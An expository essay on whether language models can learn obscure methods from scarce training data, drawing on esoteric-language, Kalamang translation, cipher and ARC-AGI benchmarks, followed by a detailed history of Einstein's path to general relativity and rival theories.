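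Researchers need access to the training data to find out whether the model remembered the method or worked it out. They would first search the data for the algorithm under all its names, and for code that uses it without naming it. Duval's algorithm would be unsuitable because textbooks and programming-contest sites explain it, so the test needs something rarer. Researchers would then train two models on the same data, except that they would withhold the single document describing the method from one of them. If only the model trained on the document can produce the method, it learned it from one exposure. If both can, the document was unnecessary. If both produce a slower method, they have substituted a different algorithm for the one described.

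Training runs vary by chance, so the researchers would have to repeat this with several algorithms. To limit the cost, they would also have to use fairly small models, which may fail to rebuild a method that a large one could. It would be cheaper to invent an algorithm and add one description of it during continued training, as Chang and colleagues did with invented facts. The experiments below instead leave the training data unchanged and use subjects that probably appear in it only rarely.

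### Programming in esoteric languages

Hobbyists design esoteric programming languages to be strange rather than useful. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and the computer can change direction as it reads them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, and Unlambda programs consist entirely of functions applied to other functions.

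Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested five leading models on 80 short problems in each of these languages. They found 684,596 projects tagged as Python on the code-hosting site GitHub, compared with 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace, 86 as Befunge-98, 25 as Unlambda and 11 as Shakespeare. The tags miss many projects, and a model trained on even 11 has had more than one exposure. The prompts also included each language's documentation, so the models did not have to rely on memory for the rules.

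The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the esoteric languages, solving 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It had up to five rounds in which it could see the output from running its code and correct its mistakes. No model solved any problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in these languages.

Examples and retries made little difference. Three solved examples in the prompt raised the average score by less than one percentage point. Giving GPT-5.4 eight independent attempts at each Befunge-98 problem instead of one raised its score from 5.0% to 8.8%. The workshop version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new.

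Sharma and Chopra attribute the failures to scarce training data, but their results don't closely match the number of tagged projects in each language. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran but did the wrong thing, while 70–100% of its programs in the other three languages failed before they could start. One of those three, Whitespace, has more tagged projects than Befunge-98. Whitespace may be hard to write however many examples a model has seen, because all its meaningful characters are invisible.

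### What tools and feedback change

Scores rose much higher when models could work as programmers do. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, the same problems but left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could run their programs any number of times and keep useful files from one problem to the next. They had three submissions per problem, and after each one they were shown only how many of six hidden tests it had passed.

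On average across the four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest agent, solved 11.3%. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in Whitespace, where it had solved none in the earlier experiment.

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, an approach Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. In Python, the agent can name memory cells and reuse a routine for addition, so it doesn't have to keep track of where each value is stored while editing a long row of Brainfuck symbols.

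When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29 solved Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Both models did almost as well with JavaScript as with Python, and with Rust GPT-5.4 solved 79 and Opus 55. Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved far more problems than in the first experiment, where its best result was 5, so unlimited test runs and saved files must account for part of the improvement.

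Metaprogramming resembles the substitution in the Lyndon example, because the agent does most of the work in a language it knows well. But the agent must still understand what each Brainfuck command does to write a generator that produces working Brainfuck. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, which compares agents in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, also found that they got around unfamiliar languages by trying out solutions in Python first.

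Sharma and colleagues then tested whether weaker agents lacked only the strategy. They gave three of them written advice, based mostly on Opus 4.6's work, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test before submitting. In a second condition, the agents also received a small library of working Python code that contained no solutions to the problems.

| Brainfuck problems solved out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
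|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could use the strategy once someone had built the difficult parts, but could not build those parts from a description. The library also handled tasks such as allocating memory cells and printing decimal numbers, so their gains don't measure how well they had learned Brainfuck. Haiku 4.5 hardly improved even with the library.

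More test runs helped only some agents. As Sharma and colleagues raised the limit from three runs per problem to unlimited runs, Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Opus 4.6, the best agent, solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 because it found a reusable method early. A model that fails at an obscure algorithm on the first attempt may therefore succeed with an interpreter and time to experiment, but only if it can use its errors to work out what to change.

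### Languages that a model may never have seen

The prompts in *EsoLang-Bench* contained documentation, so its results cannot show how much the models remembered. A test with FORM, a specialist language for long algebraic calculations, gives better evidence of this. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks. Four models also attempted a second set of 44 tasks and again wrote no valid programs. The paper therefore calls FORM a "zero-shot language", meaning one that models have no usable knowledge of.

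Results on a third set of 32 tasks contradict that label. Without documentation, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of them and GLM-5.2 completed 40.6%, and running the programs confirmed that the models had some competence. The paper attributes the difference to the third set being close to general symbolic programming, while the other two depend on FORM's own idioms. A model can't guess the spelling of a command, so these models must have learned some FORM in training. They had probably retained the common parts of the language and lost the rare ones, and a test on the rare parts alone would have suggested that they had never seen it.

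It is just as difficult to prove that a model has never seen a language. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, a 2026 paper on the new languages Gleam and MoonBit, assumes that its models had not read any code in them but acknowledges that this cannot be verified. Neither language is among the 358 that the developers of Qwen 3 list as supported, but the model could still have read code in them. The languages' age is somewhat better evidence. Gleam reached version 1.0 in March 2024 and MoonBit was still in alpha testing in late 2023, so there was little code to collect.

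One way to test a model on a language it has never seen is to invent one. RosettaBench's *LLM Benchmark 2026* replaces Python's vocabulary with new words, different for each problem, and has models use them to solve programming-contest problems. The best of 16 models scored 88%, so at least one could apply a vocabulary it had never seen. For 14 of the 16, the most common error was slipping back into ordinary Python. GPT-5.4 nano solved 70% of the problems in Python and 0.7% in the main test with invented words. The benchmark is an independent project, not a peer-reviewed study. Its invented languages also keep Python's structure, so they are much easier than Brainfuck for a model that knows Python. Sharma and Chopra make the same point about an earlier experiment, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

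The alternative is to use a model whose training data are older than the language, such as the model trained on text from before 1931 that can write Python from examples in its prompt.

### Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

Kalamang is an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book tests whether a model can translate Kalamang using only reference material in the prompt. *Cartridges* (2025) describes this material as a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. Early results seemed to show that a model could learn a language by reading its rules.

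In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's grammatical explanations from its translated examples and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many characters and words match a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
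|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for nearly all of its benefit. The explanations alone roughly doubled the score, but the word list, which contains no grammar, helped at least as much, so the improvement doesn't show that Gemini learned grammar from the explanations. Aycock and colleagues found that they could predict the scores from the proportion of words in the test sentences that appeared in the prompt. The explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the words they contained.

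A much smaller system also did about as well. Aycock and colleagues trained a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on the book's example sentences for an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang and 28.6 translating into English. Gemini, with the same sentences in its prompt, scored 26.6 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English.

Later work with a stronger model supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 on Kalamang with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. The grammar helped substantially on its own but added little to the sentence pairs. Since the grammar contains over 1,000 translated examples, some of the improvement from 17.4 to 44.7 may come from those examples rather than its explanations.

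Models can use grammatical rules when the task requires it and the rules come in a convenient form. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a version with its words rearranged. It did best with example sentences and a list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, but this was at most 3% better than the examples alone. A 2026 paper, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tries to train this ability directly by rewarding models for making good use of grammars and dictionaries in the prompt.

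Translation is unusually hard to learn from explanations, because it depends on vocabulary, and a model can't work out the Kalamang word for "fish" from a rule. Duval's algorithm has only three rules and no vocabulary, so a description might be enough. Still, a model may learn more from a web page that applies the rules to "banana" than from one that only states them.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

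Some tasks have a common version and a rare one that is no harder. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "Hello" into "Uryyb", and a shift of 12 turns it into "Tqxxa". The procedure is the same, but the 13-place version, rot-13, is much more common than shifts of 12 or 14 because internet forums have long used it to hide puzzle solutions and plot details.

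*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used shift ciphers and ten other tasks to test whether language models do better at what is common in their training data. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains why shift ciphers suit this purpose. Larger shifts take more steps to decode, but a shift's size does not determine how common it is. Rot-1 and rot-3 are common in tutorials, and rot-13 is common on forums. If only the number of steps mattered, accuracy would fall steadily as the shift grew, so a peak at 13 would suggest memorization. The hidden message can also be any text, so researchers can compare likely sentences with unlikely ones.

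The effect persisted in o1, the first model that OpenAI trained specifically to reason at length. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, like the five older models in the comparison, was more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. It also wrote more tokens when the task was a rare variant or the answer was unlikely. Long reasoning can hide part of the frequency effect, because a model that works through the alphabet letter by letter may get a rare cipher right but need more steps. These results are two years old and are weak evidence of how accurate current models would be.

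Altered rules create a similar contrast. Most written arithmetic is in base ten, where 48 plus 27 is 75. In base nine, the method is the same except that one carries at nine, so 48 plus 27 is 76. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared performance on the standard and altered versions of such tasks. GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 did consistently worse on the altered versions of 11 tasks, according to the summary of the results in *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023).

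*Reasoning or Reciting?* found that models which did better under the usual rules mostly did better under altered ones too. This suggests that some of their skill carried over and that they had not only memorised the standard versions. The paper concludes that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The same is probably true of an obscure algorithm. A model may be good enough at sorting to follow most of a strange variant, then fall back on the familiar version at the one step that differs, as the models in RosettaBench fell back on Python.

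### Finding a rule from a few examples

In all these tasks, someone tells the model the rule or at least names it. The ARC-AGI puzzles don't state the rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public.

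The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and cost $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The competition entries were small and cheap, so the comparison overstates how fast the leading models improved, but current models can infer many rules of this kind.

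ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of short games without instructions. The player must discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If the second-best of ten first-time human players needed $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needed $a$, the model receives

$$\min\!\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

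for that level. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%, and later levels count for more. A score of 63% could therefore mean that a model finished everything with about 26% more actions than the human, or that it matched the human on some levels and failed the rest.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

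The two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it retains between requests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Astra can therefore lose a discovery that it doesn't write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

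Reasoning effort affected Astra's scores much more when its memory was limited. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. The Standard runs also cost less with more reasoning, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

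GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, gained in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed old context, against 7.8% in the official test. That is about a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

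The Standard score allows a like-for-like comparison between models. But the Provider Adapter score is probably the better guide to whether Astra can find unfamiliar rules, because a person playing one of these games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark. An earlier test shows why he makes this distinction. Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

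Like the coding agents, the best players rewrote an unfamiliar problem in a familiar kind of notation. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. ARC Prize gave the first milestone award in the benchmark's open competition to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

The games may have been less unfamiliar to the models than they were meant to be. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the real ones. The Decoder describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but in one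 that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Astra also came out after the format was public, so it may also have been trained extensively on similar games, even if it had never seen the ones in the test.

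## What Einstein had to work with, and how far it fixed the answer

Physicists in 1911 had little reason to think that gravity was an unsolved problem. Newton's theory predicted the motions of the planets almost perfectly. Mercury was the clear exception, and unseen matter near the Sun seemed a likely explanation. Zahavy bases his argument against language models partly on this shortage of data that conflicted with Newton's theory. Even so, most of the ingredients of general relativity were in print by 1911. Whether they were enough depends on how many different theories someone could have built from them.

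### What was in print in 1900 and in 1911

| Ingredient | In print from | 1900 cutoff | Cutoff at the end of 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's unexplained motion | 1859 | yes | yes |
| Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | 1868 | yes | yes |
| Precise comparison of inertial and gravitational mass | 1890 | yes | yes |
| Ricci and Levi-Civita's survey of tensor calculus | 1901 | no | yes |
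| Special relativity | 1905 | no | yes |
| Equivalence principle | 1907 | no | yes |
| Minkowski's spacetime | 1908 | no | yes |
| Einstein's first figure for the bending of starlight | 1911 | no | yes |
| Gravity as the metric of spacetime | 1913 | no | no |

A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to invent special relativity before it could start on general relativity. It would also lack Hermann Minkowski's spacetime, which combines space and time in one geometry. Observers in relative motion disagree about distances and durations, but they all agree on the interval

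$$ds^2 = c^2dt^2 - dx^2 - dy^2 - dz^2.$$

In general relativity, the metric $g_{\mu\nu}$ replaces these fixed coefficients with ones that vary from place to place.

The 1900 cutoff excludes less of the mathematics. Tensor calculus is a method of writing equations that keep the same form in every coordinate system. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published their survey of it in 1901, but Ricci had been writing about it since the 1880s.

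Training text with a 1911 cutoff would include special relativity and the equivalence principle, but not the idea that gravity is curved spacetime. Hardly anyone had connected mathematicians' work on curved spaces with physicists' work on falling bodies. One exception was the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, who suggested in the 1870s that matter might consist of small variations in the curvature of space, but had no equations for the idea.

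Some of what a model would read is misleading. Norton (2005), in *Einstein, Nordström and the Early Demise of Scalar, Lorentz Covariant Theories*, describes how Henri Poincaré and Minkowski each made a small correction to Newton's law of gravity to fit it to special relativity. Minkowski calculated that his correction would change the planets' motions too little for astronomers to notice. A reader of these papers could reasonably have concluded that Newton's law needed only a minor change.

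The table can also hide leakage. Zahavy says the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös verified the equality of the two masses to one part in a billion. But Eötvös's 1890 publication claimed about one part in 20 million, and the full account of his group's more precise work came out only in 1922. A tester who supplied the better figure would give a 1911 model slightly more information than its library contained.

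### From falling bodies to curved spacetime, 1907–1912

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein tried to bring gravity into it. Newton's theory describes gravity by a potential $\phi$, a single number at each point, which depends on the density of matter $\rho$ through Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2\phi = 4\pi G\rho.$$

In this equation a change in the matter alters the potential everywhere at once, which conflicts with special relativity. The obvious repair is to add a term for change over time, so that the effect travels at the speed of light. Norton reconstructs the difficulty that Einstein then met. If gravity gives a body at rest an acceleration $g$, a body moving horizontally at speed $v$ falls with

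$$a = g\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}\right).$$

A hot gas, whose molecules move faster, would therefore fall more slowly than a cold one. For air at room temperature, the effect is a few parts in a trillion, far too small for any experiment of the time to detect. Einstein nevertheless assumed as a principle that all bodies fall alike. By his own later account, he probably did not yet know of Eötvös's measurements. He gave up on fitting gravity into special relativity and proposed the equivalence principle instead. Norton considers this hasty, because other physicists soon found theories consistent with both special relativity and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass.

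Einstein published nothing more on gravity until 1911. He returned to it, as Einstein (1911), in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light*, explained, because he had realised that astronomers could test one of the consequences. A light beam that crosses an accelerating lift follows a curved path as seen from inside, so by the equivalence principle gravity must also bend light. For a ray that passes a body of mass $M$ at distance $\Delta$ from its centre, *Propagation of Light* gives the deflection as

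$$\frac{2GM}{c^2\Delta}.$$

For the Sun, $GM/c^2$ is 1.48 km and the radius is 696,000 km, so light that grazes the edge turns through $4.2\times10^{-6}$ radians, or 0.87 arcseconds. Einstein rounded the angle to $4\times10^{-6}$, which gives his published figure of 0.83. *Studies of inflation and dark energy with coupled scalar fields* (2015) recounts that the German astronomer Johann von Soldner had reached 0.84 arcseconds a century earlier with Newton's mechanics. A model trained on historical text that produced a similar figure might therefore have treated light as ordinary falling particles.

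In February 1912 Einstein proposed a theory for gravitational fields that do not change over time, with the speed of light $c$ as the potential. Within a month he found that, under this theory, masses held together in a rigid, weightless frame would start to move with nothing pushing them. To prevent this he added a term for the energy of the gravitational field, so that gravity became one of its own sources. After this change, the equivalence principle held only in infinitely small regions.

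By August, Einstein was convinced that the metric should replace Newton's potential. A rotating disc helps show why gravity might involve geometry. According to special relativity, measuring rods laid along the moving rim contract, while rods laid along a radius do not. More rods therefore fit around the rim, and the ratio of circumference to diameter exceeds $\pi$, its value in Euclid's geometry. If acceleration can change geometry, the equivalence principle suggests that gravity can too.

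### The near miss and the Entwurf theory

Einstein knew too little mathematics to write equations for a varying metric. He turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who was now a professor of mathematics in Zurich. A fellow student later recalled him saying, "Grossmann, you must help me, otherwise I'll go crazy!" Einstein could describe what he was looking for, and Grossmann searched the literature and found it in the work of Riemann, Ricci and Levi-Civita.

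Einstein's research notes from this period survive as the Zurich notebook. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, follows them almost page by page. Einstein first tried setting the Ricci tensor $R_{\mu\nu}$, a measure of curvature, proportional to the energy and momentum of matter, $T_{\mu\nu}$. When he examined weak fields, he found that conservation of energy and momentum would then force matter to have the same density everywhere, so the theory could not even describe a star. He removed the problem by changing the equation to

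$$\Box\left(h_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta_{\mu\nu}h\right) = -2\kappa T_{\mu\nu},$$

where $\eta_{\mu\nu}$ is Minkowski's flat metric, $h_{\mu\nu}$ is the small departure from it, $h$ is the sum of its diagonal components, $\kappa$ is a constant proportional to Newton's $G$, and $\Box$ is the operator that describes waves travelling at the speed of light. This is exactly the weak-field form of general relativity, three years early.

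Einstein rejected this equation because he assumed that a weak, unchanging field affects only the rate of clocks and leaves space flat, whereas the equation makes space curve around a star. He thought this meant it failed to reproduce Newton's theory. He was mistaken, because slow bodies hardly respond to the curvature of space. For Mercury, which moves at about 48 km a second, the effect is only about $v^2/c^2$, or one part in 40 million, of Newton's attraction. Straumann finds the mistake puzzling, since Einstein had warned in a 1912 paper that space might not be flat and had given the rotating disc as an example.

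According to Janssen and Renn's *Arch and scaffold* (2015), Einstein rejected a second candidate in the notebook for a different reason. To compare a complicated field equation with Newton's, a physicist chooses coordinates in which most of the extra terms vanish. Physicists today make this choice for one calculation and may use different coordinates for another problem. Einstein made the choice part of the theory, so the shortened equation had to work in every situation. He wanted to treat the centrifugal force on a merry-go-round as a kind of gravity, but his choice excluded rotating coordinates. He dropped the candidate, then published the same equations in November 1915.

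In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the Entwurf theory after the German word for "draft" in the paper's title. It already described gravity by a metric and contained nearly everything in general relativity except the right field equations. Einstein and Grossmann built the theory's field equations from the conservation of energy and momentum and an analogy with electromagnetism. These equations kept their form in only some coordinate systems, a limitation Einstein called an "ugly dark spot" in a letter to Lorentz.

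Einstein soon found a reason to accept the defect. In his "hole argument" he imagined an empty region surrounded by matter. If the field equations hold in all coordinates, smoothly relabelling the points inside the hole, while changing nothing outside it, gives a second field that also satisfies the equations, so the matter does not determine the field. For two years this argument persuaded him that equations of the kind he eventually adopted were impossible. He later recognised that the two fields describe the same physical situation.

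Einstein kept the Entwurf theory even after finding that it did not fully explain Mercury's orbit. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) analyses about 50 pages of calculations that he made with his friend Michele Besso, mostly in June 1913. Einstein and Besso's first result for the extra turn of the orbit was about 1,800 arcseconds per century, and Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. They had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and the formula squares the mass, so the answer was a hundred times too large. The theory's correct prediction was 18 arcseconds, while astronomers put the unexplained motion at 45 ± 5. Einstein did not mention the discrepancy in print. Janssen and Renn think that keeping the theory was reasonable, because some other cause could account for the rest of the motion.

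### November 1915

Einstein abandoned the Entwurf theory because of two other problems. In September 1915 he found that it did not treat rotation as he had claimed. In October he found a flaw in his 1914 proof that general requirements led only to the Entwurf equations. Straumann notes that the 1913 paper had also wrongly claimed a unique result. Einstein had therefore twice been wrong to believe that his principles allowed only one set of equations.

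According to Janssen and Renn, he then kept most of the mathematical framework and changed one definition. By analogy with electricity, he had defined the gravitational field as the gradient of the metric (its rate of change from place to place). He replaced this with a combination of three such gradients, which led him back to the equations from the Zurich notebook. He sent four papers to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, one a week.

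- On 4 November he proposed the equations he had abandoned in the notebook, which hold in a wide but still limited range of coordinates.
- On 11 November he extended them to all coordinates, at the cost of assuming that all matter is ultimately electromagnetic.
- On 18 November he explained Mercury's orbit.
- On 25 November he dropped the assumption about matter and added the missing term.

The final equations were equivalent to

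$$R_{\mu\nu} = \kappa\left(T_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}g_{\mu\nu}T\right),$$

where $T$, the trace of $T_{\mu\nu}$, is for ordinary matter essentially its density. Einstein needed the term with $T$ to make energy and momentum balance. Mercury could not have told him to add it, because $T$ is zero in the empty space through which the planet moves. A theory can therefore give the right orbit for Mercury and still be wrong inside matter.

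An identity that Luigi Bianchi published in 1902 would have shortened Einstein's search. It implies that the combination $R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}Rg_{\mu\nu}$, where $R$ is the trace of the Ricci tensor, satisfies the condition for conservation for any metric. Straumann points out that Einstein did not know the identity in 1915, so he had to find the combination by trial and correction.

The mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem in Göttingen and presented field equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein's last paper. He seemed to have got there first until historians found the page proofs of his paper. Hilbert had started from the right quantity, the curvature scalar $R$, but the proofs include a restriction on coordinates that he adopted because he accepted the hole argument. The version published in March 1916 omits it. Hilbert's work isn't an independent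 discovery of general relativity in any case, since Einstein had lectured in Göttingen on the Entwurf theory that summer.

Later in life, Einstein claimed that only a formal mathematical principle could have led him to the equations. Janssen and Renn call this claim highly misleading and give more weight to the physical reasoning he had built up around the Entwurf theory. But they concede that they cannot tell from the documents whether he first changed the definition of the field or first went back to Riemann's mathematics. He needed both, one to make the equations hold in enough coordinate systems and the other to conserve energy and momentum.

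### Calculating Mercury's orbit and the bending of light

In Newton's theory, a single planet retraces the same ellipse for ever. General relativity changes the equation for the shape of the orbit by one term. If $r$ is the planet's distance from the Sun, $u$ stands for $1/r$ and $\varphi$ is the angle the planet has covered, the equation in Einstein's paper of 18 November amounts to

$$\left(\frac{du}{d\varphi}\right)^2 = C + Du - u^2 + \alpha u^3.$$

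Here $C$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the planet's energy and angular momentum, and $\alpha = 2GM/c^2$ is about 2.95 km for the Sun. Only the last term is new. It is smaller than the term before it by the factor $\alpha/r$, about one part in 20 million for Mercury. It makes the planet swing through slightly more than half a turn between its nearest and farthest points, so the ellipse slowly rotates. Over a full orbit the extra angle is

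$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{3\pi\alpha}{a(1-e^2)} = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}.$$

For Mercury, $a$ is 57.91 million km and $e$ is 0.2056, so $1-e^2$ is 0.9577. This gives

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi\times 1.477\ \text{km}}{5.791\times10^{7}\ \text{km}\times 0.9577} \approx 5.02\times10^{-7}\ \text{radians},$$

or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury takes 87.97 days to go round the Sun and completes 415.2 orbits in a century. Multiplying the two gives 43.0 arcseconds per century.

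The paper, translated by Janssen and Renn, also compares the formula's predictions with observations of other planets. The formula gives an advance of 4 arcseconds per century for the Earth and 1 for Mars, where astronomers had reported 11 and 9. Einstein gave these discrepancies little weight. It's hard to see a nearly circular orbit turn, and he judged that the observations clearly established an advance only for Mercury.

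The same paper doubled the bending of starlight. The equations of 1915 curve space as well as slowing clocks, and the two effects contribute equally to the path of a ray near the Sun. The deflection becomes

$$\frac{4GM}{c^2\Delta},$$

which is 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge (Einstein gave 1.7). The missing half came from the curvature of space that he had refused to accept in 1912. Light travels so fast that it responds to this curvature as strongly as to the slowing of clocks, whereas a planet barely notices it. A model that reached only the equivalence principle would naturally predict 0.87, so this one number shows whether a theory has gone further.

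### Nordström's rival theory

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström took the approach that Einstein had abandoned in 1907. He described gravity by a scalar field, one number at each point, within special relativity. By 1913 his theory conserved energy and momentum and gave a closed system at rest equal inertial and gravitational mass. Einstein contributed many of the ideas. In a lecture that September, he set out four requirements for a theory of gravity:

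1. Energy and momentum are conserved.
2. Closed systems have equal inertial and gravitational mass.
3. The theory reduces to special relativity as a limiting case.
4. Observable laws do not depend on the absolute value of the gravitational potential.

He said that Nordström's theory and his own Entwurf theory both met them. These demands were therefore too weak to pick out one theory.

Nordström's theory turned out to involve curved spacetime too. In 1914 Einstein and the Dutch physicist Adriaan Fokker showed that its interval could be written as

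$$ds^2 = \Phi^2\left(dx^2 + dy^2 + dz^2 - c^2dt^2\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the gravitational potential, and that its field equation was $R = kT$, with $k$ a constant. In this form, curvature was proportional to matter more than a year before general relativity. Norton regards it as evidence that even the most conservative approach led away from flat spacetime, although he doubts that Nordström would have got there so soon without Einstein pressing him.

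The two theories predict different paths for light. A ray follows a path on which $ds^2 = 0$. In Nordström's theory the factor $\Phi^2$ then cancels, so the ray goes straight, as it would without gravity. General relativity has no such common factor, and the ray bends.

Einstein came close to Nordström's theory. Norton shows that Einstein's first field equation of 1912, rewritten in terms of curvature, was the same as Nordström's final one for matter at rest and free of stress. He argues that Einstein's 1912 theory would have become exactly Nordström's if Einstein had already known Max von Laue's results on how stress adds to a body's mass. Knowing more of the physics of the day could have led Einstein to a consistent theory that was wrong.

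| Theory | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström | −7″ | 0 |
| Entwurf | +18″ | 0.87″ |
| General relativity | +43″ | 1.75″ |
| Observation | +45″ ± 5″ | not measured until 1919 |

Nordström's theory makes Mercury's orbit turn backwards, by one sixth of the amount that general relativity predicts. Physicists didn't treat this as fatal at first. In 1914 Nordström calculated the effect for the Earth, 0.0065 arcseconds a year, and dismissed it as tiny compared with the effect of the other planets. Einstein's Entwurf theory also failed on Mercury, and *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) concludes that before 1915 no observation could decide between the two. Einstein's main objection to Nordström's theory in 1913 was philosophical. In that theory a body becomes easier to accelerate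 when other masses come near, whereas Einstein believed that the other masses in the universe gave a body its inertia.

Pitts (2017), in *Progress and Gravity*, argues that before the Mercury result it was more reasonable to prefer Nordström's theory, because it needed one potential instead of ten and Einstein's theoretical arguments against it were unsound. He puts the case in terms of probability. If $N$ is Nordström's theory, $G$ is general relativity and $E$ is the Mercury evidence, then

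$$\frac{P(N\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid N)}{P(E\mid G)}.$$

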